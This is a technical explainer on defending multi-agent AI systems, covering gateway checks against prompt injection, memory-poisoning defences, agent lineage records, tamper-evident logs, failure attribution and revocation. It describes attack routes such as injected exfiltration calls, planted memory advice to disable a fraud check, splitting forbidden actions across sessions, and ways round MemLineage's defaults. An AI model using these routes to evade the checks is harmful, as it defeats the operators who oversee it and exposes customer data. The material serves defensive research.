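Muruaga tested the checks by assuming that an attacker already controls which action the model chooses. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and team-chat tasks, he inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call, so the result depends on the gateway and not on how well the model resists manipulation. On two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, he used fixed histories and tested whether the gateway would allow the attacker's action.

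| Benchmark | Type of attack | Success without checks | Success with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | Disruptive (200 tools) | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Stealthy (200 tools) | 100% | 30.0% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100%, by domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
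| AgentDojo | Manipulation, such as false calendar entries | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The fixed-history tests start at 100 percent because every attack counts as successful unless the gateway stops it. Some AgentDojo attacks fail even without checks, for example because the agent hasn't yet found the data the attacker wants.

Removing a single pair from the InjecAgent rules raised successful data theft from 0 to 39.9 percent, so one omission can undo much of the protection. The 60.4 percent for direct harm has a different cause, because those attacks need only one action within the agent's scope and there is no combination to block. The stealthy attacks that remained on Agent Security Bench used two data-export tools that were labelled in the test as "write" instead of "send outside". An existing rule would have blocked both if they had been labelled correctly.

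Across 609 AgentDojo combinations of a user's task and an attack, 18 attacks succeeded despite the checks. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was of the same type as the user's task. Twelve of these created calendar events and two changed scheduled payments. The other four attacks deleted files, and they succeeded because no rule forbade reading and deleting in the same session. A rule against that pair would also stop an agent from reading a folder and deleting its outdated files.

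The checks also blocked legitimate work. Muruaga measured this with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 combinations of tasks and attacks. In one setting, the gateway refused every action that needed approval. In the other, a simulated person approved actions that had passed all the other checks.

| AgentDojo domain | Tasks completed without checks | Approval always refused | Approval simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
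| Office | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Team chat | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Overall, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused approval and by 8.6 points when the simulated person gave it. A real person might take longer or make mistakes, which the simulation doesn't measure.

These results come from a single-author preprint. Muruaga wrote separate rules for each benchmark and corrected faulty configurations before the final runs. The zeros therefore show that the gateway enforces rules written for known attacks, but not how well another team's rules would handle attacks that team hadn't anticipated. He also designed 23 attacks against the system, with 24 harmful variants, and the gateway blocked all but one. His code and data are public, so other researchers can repeat most of the tests.

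### Rules about what influenced an action

A forbidden-pair rule blocks a notice after any agent has read the logs, even if the notice contains nothing from them. FORGE, the monitor described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, can limit the block to notices that the logs may have influenced, because it records dependencies between events in a graph. In this graph, a model's output depends on every message in its context, and a tool's result depends on the call that produced it.

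FORGE's rules use Datalog. A rule for the status page might look like this, where `:-` means "if":

```
from_logs(e) :- reads_logs(e).
from_logs(e) :- depends_on(e, d), from_logs(d).
refuse(a)    :- publishes(a), from_logs(a).
```

The first line marks any event that reads the logs. The second marks everything that depends on a marked event, through any number of agents. The third blocks any marked publication. A notice writer that works only from the original alert could therefore publish while another agent reads the logs.

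The graph records possible influence, so a rule based on it can also block harmless actions. Once the coordinator has read the log reader's report, everything it writes carries the mark, including a task for the notice writer that mentions nothing from the logs. A designer could add an exception for reports in the checked four-field form, but the rule's safety would then depend on that form.

In one small test of FORGE with GPT-4.1-mini, a prompt that prohibited data theft stopped none of five attacks, while FORGE's rules stopped all five and allowed all five legitimate emails. Average time per task rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the policy.

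Another test used a team of five agents that searches US drug labels. Before each search, an agent needed a supervisor's approval for its current session, and its user needed the right to access the data. Without FORGE, the team made 40 unauthorised searches in 15 trials, five for each of three questions. With FORGE it made none, and agents whose searches were refused requested approval and tried again. The team answered correctly in every trial, with or without FORGE. With FORGE, average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents.

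FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline customer-service tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on retail ones. As in Reddy and colleagues' airline experiment, software checks can improve results by making an agent correct a forbidden action. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the airline tasks fell from 82.5 to 81.0 percent.

FORGE reduced task completion more on AgentDojo. The researchers used GPT-4o, an older model, and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Adding FORGE reduced successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 percent, but it also reduced completion of tasks without an attack from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. A stricter policy, which refused most consequential actions after the agent had read untrusted text, lowered completion to 33.2 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Muruaga's because the models and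 attack methods differ.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if it intercepts every relevant action and records every relevant influence. It misses network traffic that does not pass through the software libraries it monitors. It can also miss an influence if one monitored function starts several tasks at once and no other monitoring point records their messages.

### Checking each call more closely

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks the arguments of each call. A rule might allow messages only to one named colleague, and Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. The shop could permit the notice writer to publish only three approved texts. None would contain a customer's name, so this would block the leak without checking the session's history. Argument checks work less well for free text, because a pattern can't reliably detect whether a paragraph reveals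 something private.

Progent has a model write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes as the work proceeds. In the main tests, GPT-4o wrote the policies, and the system automatically approved every policy expansion to represent a careless user. The attack success rate still fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on Agent Security Bench. When a person reviewed the AgentDojo policies, no attacks succeeded. Only 6 percent of the proposed changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have relatively few to approve.

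Shi and colleagues also applied one policy to a team of a coordinator and six specialists. The policy prevented more than 95 percent of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Because Progent can update its policy during a task, it could remove permission to publish after an agent reads the logs. This would have the same effect as an ordered composition rule, but only if the model proposed the change.

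Muruaga compared his system with an earlier version of Progent on AgentDojo, using handwritten rules for both. No attack succeeded against either, and average task completion was 1.6 points higher with Progent. Many of these attacks try to send data or money to the wrong recipient, which a rule can catch by checking the arguments of a single call, so the benchmark is probably a weak test of whether composition rules add protection. The shop could use both methods for the repair, with fixed texts for notices and a composition rule for any publication that needs free text.

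### Harm that composition rules miss

A single permitted action can cause harm on its own. The deployer could release a bad patch, or the notice writer could publish a name that was already in its task description. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes attacks in which an agent puts private data from its context into the arguments of a legitimate call. The call has the correct format, but the user never authorised that use of the data. The proposed defence checks the purpose, the destination and each field before the tool runs.

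Coarse action types create a similar gap. If "edit calendar" covers both moving a meeting and inviting an attacker, a rule about types can't separate them. Finer types help, but each one adds work for whoever writes the rules. Muruaga proposes four steps:

1. Assign every tool to an action type.
2. List the outcomes to prevent.
3. Work out the shortest sequence that produces each outcome, and forbid a pair or an ordered sequence within it.
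4. Calculate the share of listed outcomes that the rules cover.

His tests used small rule sets, with three to nine pairs and up to eight ordered sequences. He reports full coverage for the office tasks, which used 32 tools, but four file deletions succeeded in those tasks because a pair was missing from the rules. The coverage figure includes only outcomes that somebody listed, so full coverage doesn't establish that the rules are complete.

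FORGE lets people write rules in ordinary language and have a model translate them into Datalog, which saves some of this work. But the model may omit a condition or add one that nobody intended. Someone should check that the rules cover every requirement and add nothing else.

Some leaks don't appear in any single session, however detailed its history. Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that may disclose when its user is free but not why the user is busy. If a busy period is an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers slot 10. If it is a confidential interview, it offers slot 11. Both slots are free in both cases, so each offer is acceptable on its own, but the choice reveals the reason. The rule must therefore compare two runs, t and u:

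if task(t) = task(u) and permitted data(t) = permitted data(u), then disclosure(t) = disclosure(u).

Any single run satisfies this rule, because it matches itself. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore pass every run, so it can't detect any of these leaks.

The researchers asked nine models to judge such runs step by step. Eight approved every step in all 30 tests, and the ninth objected in three, about as often as it did for harmless runs. When the models could compare both runs, eight detected all 30 leaks and Llama 4 Maverick detected 17. These were constructed examples, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't leak information this way in 80 trials. The simplest precaution is to keep the unauthorised information away from the agent that makes the disclosure. In the repair, the notice writer could receive only the start time of the outage and the affected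 payment methods.

An agent can also split a forbidden combination of actions across two sessions. This was the only harmful variant in Muruaga's own attacks that his gateway allowed, because the gateway starts each session with an empty history. On Monday, the log reader could save an extract in the incident ticket. On Tuesday, a notice writer in a new session could open the ticket and publish the extract, and the gateway would have no record that the text came from the logs. To block this, the shop would need records that outlast the session and connect the saved extract to the agent that wrote it.

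## Recording which agent created which

To connect Monday's log extract with Tuesday's notice, the shop needs a lineage record showing, for every agent, which agent created it, for what task, with what authority and under which policy decision. Ordinary logs rarely contain this information. South warns that services often log an agent's call exactly as if the user had made it, so after the deployer releases a version, the production log might contain only the engineer's name.

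### What a lineage record contains

The spawn gate writes most of the record before the agent starts, and the harness adds the end time when it stops.

| Field | Why the shop needs it |
|---|---|
| Agent's identifier | Two testers may share a model, a prompt and a name |
| Parent's identifier | Links the agent to the one that requested it |
| Human principal | Identifies the person for whom the agent ultimately acts |
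| Source of authority | The permissions may come from someone other than the parent |
| Task | A reviewer can compare the agent's actions with its instructions |
| Model and prompt version | If either turns out to be faulty, the shop can find every agent that used it |
| Granted scope | May be narrower than the scope the parent requested |
| Policy version and decision | The policy may have changed by the time anyone investigates |
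| Budget | Sets the limits on time, tool calls and further agents |
| Start, end and final state | Establishes when the agent could act and whether it finished |

Sato's draft covers many of these fields. Its creation record includes the parent's session and credential, the child's tools, actions and budget, and whether the child may depart from its assigned plan. But it has no fields for the model, prompt or policy version. If the shop later learned that one version of the tester's prompt had caused testers to skip failures, these records wouldn't help it find the affected agents.

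Refused requests also belong in the log. When a parent requests tools it doesn't have, Sato's draft records which ones. Several such refusals in a row could be an early sign that someone has manipulated the parent.

### The records from the repair

Suppose the log reader confuses the night's two releases and blames the one at 01:20 instead of the one at 02:06. The patch writer corrects the wrong code. The tests pass because they never covered the real fault, and the errors continue after the deployment. At 02:50 the engineer opens the records. The deployer's looks like this:

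```
agent             deployer-1
parent            coordinator-1
human principal   engineer on call
authority from    coordinator-1's scope;
                  engineer's approval at 02:43 for version 8f3a
task              release version 8f3a, watch errors for 10 minutes
model, prompt     model release 5.2; deployer prompt, version 7
scope             release or roll back the payment service;
                  read its error rate and configuration
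decision          allowed, policy version 31, deployer rule
budget            15 minutes, 20 tool calls, no further agents
start             02:44
end               (empty)
```

The next table shortens the other records. They all have the same human principal and policy version.

| Agent | Parent | Task | Decision | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coordinator-1 | None | Repair the payment service | Allowed | 02:12 | |
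| log-reader-1 | coordinator-1 | Find the first error and the change before it | Allowed | 02:13 | 02:16 |
| patch-writer-1 | coordinator-1 | Correct the card code from the 01:20 release | Allowed | 02:18 | 02:42 |
| tester-1 | patch-writer-1 | Run the expiry-date tests | Allowed | 02:30 | 02:38 |
| Deployer, never started | patch-writer-1 | Release the repair branch | Refused at 02:30, no rule | | |

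A creation record can't list everything an agent will later receive, so the harness logs handoffs separately:

| Time | From | To | Item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:16 | log-reader-1 | coordinator-1 | Finding |
| 02:18 | coordinator-1 | patch-writer-1 | Finding |
| 02:30 | patch-writer-1 | tester-1 | Patch |
| 02:38 | tester-1 | patch-writer-1 | Test report |
| 02:42 | patch-writer-1 | coordinator-1 | Patch and test report |
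| 02:44 | coordinator-1 | deployer-1 | Patch, as version 8f3a |

The engineer authorised the deployment. The right to release came from the coordinator's scope, which the harness set up at the engineer's request. The policy also required the separate approval at 02:43, which covers only version 8f3a. "8f3a" is the start of a hash, a short value that software computes from a file's contents, so the engineer can check that the deployer released exactly that version.

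The coordinator and the patch writer received the faulty finding, and the tester and the deployer received the patch based on it. A search for the log reader's descendants would have found none of these four agents, because the log reader created no agents. The handoff log shows only what each agent received, and an agent may have ignored part of it.

The coordinator and the deployer have no end time, so they are probably still running. An agent whose machine crashed would also have no end time, so the engineer should compare the records with the list of live processes. For such cases, Sato's draft gives a session that someone cuts off a final state of "clean", "partial" or "unknown", and the system must treat "unknown" as if the agent had left an irreversible job half done.

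### Creation, authority and information

The engineer's questions concern three different structures. The creation tree links each agent to the parent that requested it. The authority chain links each permission to whoever granted it, and eventually to a person. The information flow graph links each output to the material its writer had received.

In the repair, an agent mostly gets its authority from the agent that created it. The expired certificate is an exception, because the coordinator requests a certificate renewer but has no access to the certificate store, so the renewer's access must come from elsewhere.

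| Structure | What leads to the certificate renewer |
|---|---|
| Creation | The coordinator, which requested it |
| Authority | The person who manages certificates and granted access to the store |
| Information | The log reader, whose finding identified the expired certificate |

If the certificate manager withdraws the grant, the renewer loses access to the store even though its parent is still running. If the log reader's finding is wrong, someone has to recheck the renewer's work, even though the log reader didn't create the renewer or give it any permission.

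Sato's draft stores authority in a separate tree. Each credential has a field that identifies the credential its issuer used to grant it. The field is empty if a person issued the credential directly. An agent's authority can also change after creation. When the draft's coordinator moves budget from one running agent to another, both agents get new credentials that refer to the ones they replace.

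A parent can also give work to an agent that already exists. The draft then records an assignment but no creation, so the creation tree omits the delegation. The tree would also have missed the OpenAI agents that recruited one another on a message board.

The graph of information flow is the hardest to draw because it can contain loops. For example, the patch writer sends a patch to the tester, whose report leads to another patch. Recording each message and each version of a file as a separate item removes the loops, since no item can depend on a later one.

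### Tokens, traces and provenance graphs

Several existing tools capture parts of these structures. An OAuth delegation token names the agents in a chain of delegation in nested entries called actor claims. South recommends actor claims because they let an enforcement point log both the person and the particular agent. But a token covers only one chain. The tester's token doesn't include the log reader, whose finding started the work. The token's contents are also normally lost when it expires, unless the service logs them.

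Engineers use distributed tracing to follow a request through many programs. A trace consists of spans, one for each step, and each span has a start time, an end time and a link to the span that contains it. Greptime (2026), a company that makes a database for trace data, explains that conventional tracing has spans for web requests and database queries but none for running an agent. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for trace data, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool.

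The span for creating an agent is of limited use for tracing lineage because it typically describes setting up an agent on a remote service, such as AWS Bedrock Agents. When the coordinator's harness starts a log reader on the same machine, the trace would more likely contain an invocation span inside the coordinator's span. Since version 1.41, the conventions have distinguished such local invocations from calls to remote agents.

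Honeycomb, a monitoring company, requires a conversation identifier, an agent name and an operation type on each agent span, and accepts token counts. It advises giving every agent in a workflow a unique name. None of these fields records the granted scope, the policy decision or who approved it. A company can add its own fields, and Sato's draft puts an agent identifier on each governance span. The system computes this identifier from the parent's identifier and the number of the creation record, so an auditor with the records can recompute it to confirm the agent's lineage.

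The conventions may still change. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, reports that as of August 2026 they had moved to their own repository and still had "Development" status. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says existing software should keep its older format unless the user chooses the experimental one, so two agents in one system may produce different field names. Companies also often keep only a sample of their traces, and a program that crashes may lose spans it hasn't yet sent. Traces are therefore useful for diagnosis but can't replace the gate's own records.

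W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, is better suited to information flow. It describes the history of data in terms of entities, such as files; activities, such as editing; and agents, which can be people, organisations or software. Part of the repair would look like this:

```
editing        used                finding
patch          wasGeneratedBy      editing
patch          wasDerivedFrom      finding
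editing        wasAssociatedWith   patch-writer-1
patch-writer-1 actedOnBehalfOf     coordinator-1
```

A program can follow these lines backwards from the patch to the log reader's finding. The relation "actedOnBehalfOf" describes responsibility, not creation, so the shop would have to record separately which activity started which. PROV-AGENT, a 2025 extension, adds prompts, model calls and tool calls. Both provide a vocabulary, but the harness still has to supply accurate data.

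### Memory that outlives a session

Many agents save notes for later sessions, and a saved note may not show where its content came from. Suppose a log reader quotes the customer who typed "the fix is to turn off the fraud check". The coordinator saves a summary of the report to the shop's shared memory as a lesson about payment errors. A month later, another coordinator retrieves the lesson and asks for a deployer. A signature on the note would be valid because the first coordinator wrote it, but it wouldn't show that the advice came from a customer.

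Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, propose a system that records both who wrote a note and what the writer had retrieved at the time. Each entry contains its text, its writer, hashes of the original source and of the writer's context, a trust level, a list of parent entries and a signature. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external material, such as a web page. Each link to a parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for how much that parent influenced the new entry. The system then calculates

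trust(entry) = the highest trust level among parents whose weight exceeds τ,

where τ is a threshold that the designer sets. Since a higher level means less trust, a new entry is as suspect as its worst influential parent. Before a sensitive action, a gate checks the memory entries behind it and blocks the action if they descend from an untrusted source. The agent can still use the same entries to answer ordinary questions.

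Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label reaches the end of any series of summaries in which every link exceeds τ. The proof is a short induction, since each strong link passes on at least its parent's level. The practical difficulty is estimating the weights. The simplest method gives every retrieved entry a weight of 1, which never loses a recorded source but also marks notes that the source didn't influence. Another method asks a second model to score the influence. If its scores start at 0.9 and fall by 30 percent at each step, they are

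0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22.

When τ is 0.3, the label remains through four summaries and disappears at the fifth. The system then treats the entry as trusted by default, because it no longer counts any of the entry's parents.

The main test used fixed scripts in place of a live model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Protection | Entry from an unregistered writer | Entry saved under the agent's own name | Source that the agent summarises itself |
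|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Signatures only | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| MemLineage | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Since the scripts always produce the same result, these figures show that the mechanism works as designed but not how often it would fail in use. Tests with live models were small. In a workflow where one session summarises an untrusted document and the next acts on the summary, gpt-5.3-codex made the unwanted call in 25 percent of 20 trials without protection and in none with MemLineage, though the margin of error allows a true rate as high as 16 percent with MemLineage. A second model's rate fell from 20 percent to zero in ten trials, and a third model never attempted the call.

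Ouyang and Hou also built a deliberately gullible agent and attacked it in six banking scenarios from AgentDojo. All six attacks succeeded without protection and none with it. When the gate refused the attacker's payment, the agent completed two of the six user tasks. It completed four when the gate instead replaced the attacker's payee and amount with those from a trusted bill. The test supplied the trusted values, so a real bank would first need a reliable way to label values as trusted.

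An attacker who understands the design can get around its default settings. The researchers did this by having the agent save a note without listing its source, pushing a link's weight below the threshold, and using a long series of summaries. Stricter settings stopped all three attacks. But one of those settings blocks sensitive actions based on notes that list no source, so it also blocks sensitive actions based on an instruction the user saved directly.

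MemLineage's labels mark untrusted data but not confidential data, which Ouyang and Hou leave to other systems. The labels would help against the planted advice about the fraud check, but they wouldn't protect the customers' details in Monday's log extract. For that, the shop would need another label for private data, passed on in the same way.

### Detecting altered records

Someone who misuses an agent may also try to change its record. A hash chain makes this easier to detect. It uses a function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a short value. Changing a single letter gives a completely different value, and nobody can practically find another text with the same one. The log software links the records like this:

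h₁ = SHA-256(record 1)

h₂ = SHA-256(record 2, h₁)

h₃ = SHA-256(record 3, h₂)

and so on. Each record is stored with the hash of the one before it. Suppose a log has six records and someone changes the approval in record 3:

1. An auditor's program recomputes the hash of record 3 and gets a new value.
2. Record 4 still contains the old value, so the two don't match.
3. To hide the change, the attacker must also replace the value in record 4, which changes the hash of record 4.
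4. The same problem then arises with record 5, and so on to the end of the log.

An attacker who changes a record and can rewrite all the later ones can recompute their hashes to match, since SHA-256 needs no secret key. Signing each record with a key the attacker doesn't have prevents this.

Deleting the end of the log is easier. If someone removes records 5 and 6, records 1 to 4 still form an intact chain, because nothing in record 4 depends on later records. Muruaga points out that the chain alone can't reveal the deletion. In the repair, someone could remove everything after 02:43, and the log would look as if no deployment had taken place.

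An external anchor solves most of this problem. For example, the log software could send the latest hash and the number of records to an outside company every minute. If the anchor covers six records and the log has only four, two are missing. The anchor also exposes a rewritten chain, because the chain's final hash no longer matches the one sent to the company. Only records written since the last anchor remain unprotected, at most a minute's worth in this example.

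MemLineage stores its hashes in a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one value remains. Proving that one of 1,024 entries is in the log requires only ten other hashes. With a Merkle tree, the shop could show an auditor the deployer's record without disclosing the other entries. However, Ouyang and Hou keep the final value on the computer that runs the agent, so whoever controls that computer could replace both the log and that value.

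### No record, no action

The spawn gate starts a sub-agent only after writing the creation record. Muruaga applies the same rule to every action. If the gateway can't reach the record store, it blocks the call, so an attacker can't disable the log and then act unobserved.

This makes the agents depend on the record store. If the store is available 99.9 percent of the time, the agents can do nothing for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The store may be down just when the agents are needed, because a fault that takes down payments can take down the store too. The deployer might release a faulty version and then be unable to roll it back.

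A second store in another location would help. If the two failed independently, both would be down at the same time for less than three seconds a month. The shop could also let the deployer roll back without the store if the gateway saves a signed record locally and uploads it later. This exception should cover only actions that restore an earlier state, since an attacker might disable the store to exploit the exception. Every action also has to wait until its record is saved, and Muruaga's timings don't include this delay.

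A record written before an action proves only that the gateway allowed it, so the gateway needs to add the result afterwards. If the gateway crashes in between, the log contains a permission without an outcome, and someone has to check whether the action went ahead.

### Unexplained choices, missing agents and private data

The records can show that the patch writer received the faulty finding and then edited a certain file, but not why its model chose that edit. The harness could prompt the model for a reason and save the reply, which might give the engineer a useful clue. But the reply is another model output and may not reflect what led to the choice.

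An agent that starts outside the gate has no creation record. To find such agents, the shop has to compare its creation records with the model gateway's calls, because hash chains protect only the records that exist.

Creation records take up little space, even for thousands of agents. Full contexts take up much more because the harness resends most of the same text to the model at every step. If the patch writer makes 150 calls with an average context of 30,000 tokens, saving every context in full takes 18 million characters, at about four characters per token. Saving only what each step adds avoids most of this repetition.

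Full contexts also contain customers' details, and the approvals show an engineer's working hours. A log that stores every handoff in full would combine data the designer kept apart, so agents shouldn't be able to search it. For most purposes, the log needs only an identifier and a hash for each item, while the text stays in a separate store with its own access rules.

That separation also lets the shop erase a customer's details on request, by deleting the text and leaving the hash so that the chain remains intact. A hash of something as short as a name isn't anonymous, though, because anyone can hash a list of likely names and look for a match. The software should therefore add a long random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

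## Tracing failures, revoking authority and stopping agents

The engineer can see from the shop's records that the log reader's finding reached the coordinator and the patch writer, but can't tell from them which step made the repair fail. Researchers call the search for that step, and for the agent that took it, failure attribution.

### Finding the decisive step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a step as decisive if correcting it would have turned a failed run into a successful one. If Z is 1 for failure and 0 for success, step t is decisive when

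Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with step t corrected) = 0.

If several steps qualify, they choose the earliest. In the repair, that would be the log reader's report, because the patch writer would probably have corrected the right code if the report had named the right release.

The researchers also built Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. This took about 84 hours, or just under half an hour per run, and the experts were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels.

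GPT-4o, now an old model, did poorly on the same task. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent in 53.5 percent of runs. Its best result for finding the right step was 14.2 percent of runs, when it read the log one step at a time. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a guess can name the right agent but the wrong step, because one agent may act many times.

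Newer methods do much better. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared their method with seven others on Who&When and a newer collection, Who&When Pro. The table shows their best results, obtained with GLM-5.2, next to results for the same model reading the whole log at once.

| Method | Who&When: agent | Who&When: step | Pro: agent | Pro: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 67.4% | 69.7% |
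| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

DeFA works in four stages:

1. It links each step to the earlier steps it used, such as a tool result or another agent's conclusion.
2. A model marks every step that may have violated a requirement of the task.
3. The model traces where each suspicious step got its information, and whether later steps repeated or corrected the error.
4. The model compares the suspects and chooses the one whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run.

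In one run, an agent correctly retrieved a table of films at step 12. At step 16 another agent overlooked a film in that table, and at step 19 the system gave the wrong total. DeFA followed the links back from the answer and correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

A link between two steps doesn't show which one was wrong. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) therefore checks whether each receiving agent introduced an error, passed one on or corrected one. In the repair, the patch writer passed on the log reader's error. On four sets of failed runs, adding these checks to the links improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points, while the links alone gave mixed results.

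The high scores on Who&When Pro call for some caution because its errors were inserted, and inserted errors can leave traces that natural ones don't. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's creators made 12,326 failed runs by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the cases that then failed. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word classifier that reads each step's reasoning separately, so it can't check one step against another. It still found 95 to 100 percent of the errors in two of the collection's agent systems. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 58.8 percent in one of them.

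In that system, the recorded reasoning stops right after the inserted error. Models trained on the system's labels scored almost 100 percent, but they lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. DeFA uses such models, so it probably doesn't rely on the missing reasoning to find the error. Even so, DeFA's score of 52.7 percent on the natural failures in Who&When is a better guide to what the shop could expect.

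### Replaying the run with one step changed

These methods ask a model to judge what a correction would have done. To test this with a replay, the shop restores the system to its state just before the log reader's report, changes the release in the report from 01:20 to 02:06, and lets the other agents continue in a sandbox. According to *CatchBench* (2026), a method called AgenTracer uses runs changed in this way to train a model that locates errors.

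One replay proves little, because the same model can act differently on the same input. The shop should replay the run several times with the corrected report and several times with the faulty one. If the repair succeeds in nine of ten replays with the correction and one of ten without it, the report was very probably a cause. Replays require saved contexts, files and responses from outside services, so a log that holds only hashes isn't enough.

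The test doesn't always give a single answer. For example, the patch writer might also confuse the month with the year, whichever release it received.

| Log reader's report | Patch writer's edit | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Fails |
| Corrected | Wrong | Fails |
| Wrong | Corrected | Fails |
| Corrected | Corrected | Succeeds |

Neither correction alone makes the repair succeed, so replaying the run with one change at a time doesn't identify a decisive step. Zhang and colleagues' definition largely avoids this problem by assuming that later steps adapt correctly, but agents in a real replay may repeat their mistakes. Testing every combination of corrections soon takes many replays, since five suspicious steps have 31 combinations and ten have 1,023.

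In other cases, either of two corrections would prevent the failure. If the tester had also run a test with a real card's date format, the wrong patch would have failed, and the patch writer could have looked again. Under the earliest-error rule, the log reader is still at fault. But the shop might gain more from adding the test, which would catch bad patches whatever their cause. *POIROT* (2026) describes a method that can name several components as the origin of a fault, which suits such cases better than looking for a single origin.

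### Withdrawing one grant

The engineer doesn't need to know the cause before acting. At 02:50 the coordinator and the deployer are still running, and the engineer decides to stop them and finish the repair by hand. Revocation, the withdrawal of authority already granted, then proceeds in this order:

1. The engineer withdraws the grant that the coordinator received at 02:12. From then on, the spawn gate refuses its requests, so it can't create another agent while the software looks for existing ones.
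2. The software follows the authority chain down from that grant and finds the log reader, patch writer, tester and deployer. A certificate renewer with a separate grant from the certificate manager would not be on the list.
3. It invalidates the credentials of all five agents. This includes the three that have finished, because somebody may have copied their tokens.
4. The harness stops the coordinator and the deployer, along with any programs they started.
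5. The engineer finds out what happened to every action that was still in progress.

Stopping the processes first would leave valid credentials that another program could use. Revoking the credentials without stopping the processes would still let an agent use up compute, send messages or call a service that doesn't check for revocation.

Sato's draft combines the second and third steps. It requires the system to cancel a credential and all its descendants in one indivisible operation and record the cancellations as a single event, so the person revoking the grant doesn't have to list the agents. The draft treats ending the sessions and dealing with unfinished work as separate tasks. To help with these, the designer marks points in an agent's work where its state is consistent and no irreversible action is under way. If an agent has taken an irreversible action but has not finished, a person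 must review the case.

The deployer's credential also carries the right to roll back the release, so the engineer should confirm that they can do this themselves before revoking the credential. Alternatively, they could revoke only the right to release and let the deployer restore the earlier version.

What revocation can still prevent depends on how far an action has gone, as Zhou and Zhang point out. Applied to the shop, their distinctions look like this:

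| Action at 02:50 | Effect of revocation | What remains to be done |
|---|---|---|
| A second release, not yet requested | Blocks it | Nothing |
| A release still spreading across the servers | Doesn't stop it | Ask the release service to cancel |
| A refund request that timed out | Blocks a retry | Ask the payment provider whether the refund went through |
| A completed release | None | Roll it back |
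| A published notice with a customer's name | None | Remove the notice, though people may have read it |

As in Zhu and Wang's payment example, the shop should treat the refund as made until the payment provider answers.

### Short-lived credentials and live checks

A withdrawn credential keeps working until services stop accepting it. Short-lived credentials limit this delay because they expire and the issuer does not renew them after withdrawal. Services can also run a live check, in which they query a central server to see whether a credential is still valid.

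Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest a way to calculate how many operations could still go through:

operations = v × (T + d).

Here v is the agent's rate of operations, T is how long a service relies on a permission before checking it again, and d is how long the withdrawal takes to reach whatever checks the permission. Suppose an agent makes two calls per second and d is one second.

| Arrangement | Longest exposure | Calls |
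|---|---|---|
| Credential valid for one hour | 3,601 seconds | 7,202 |
| Credential valid for one minute | 61 seconds | 122 |
| Live check, with each answer reused for 10 seconds | 11 seconds | 22 |
| Live check on every call | 1 second | 2 |

The live check leaves the least time for a revoked credential to be used, but it makes every call depend on the central server. If that server goes down, the shop must either stop the agents or accept credentials it can't verify. One-minute credentials are probably adequate for searching logs. A single release can take payments offline, so the production gateway should check the credential live for each release and refuse the release if the server doesn't respond.

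The exposures in the table start when somebody withdraws the grant. The deployer started at 02:44 and the engineer opened the records at 02:50, so noticing the problem took six minutes, longer than every exposure except the first.

### An agent with two sources of authority

Stopping every agent below a withdrawn grant works when each agent has only one source of authority. But suppose the shop runs one tester for several teams, and the payment coordinator and a website coordinator have both authorised it. If the engineer withdraws the payment coordinator's grant to the tester and the software stops every agent below that grant, the website team loses its tester too.

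VERA is a system for such cases. As Zhou and Zhang describe it, a shared agent retains its access while at least one independent path of authorisation remains valid. Liu and colleagues represent grants as arrows in a graph G that starts from trusted sources, such as the engineer. If someone withdraws grant e, the agents that lose their authority are

reach(G) − reach(G without e),

where reach means all agents that a chain of valid grants connects to a trusted source. The software lists these agents, removes the grant, makes the list again and revokes only the agents that have disappeared. For 2,000 agents, this took about two milliseconds, not counting the time to check signatures.

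The tester is still on the second list because the website coordinator's grant leads to it. But it should lose access to the payment service's code, which only the payment coordinator granted. So the shop has to make this calculation separately for each permission.

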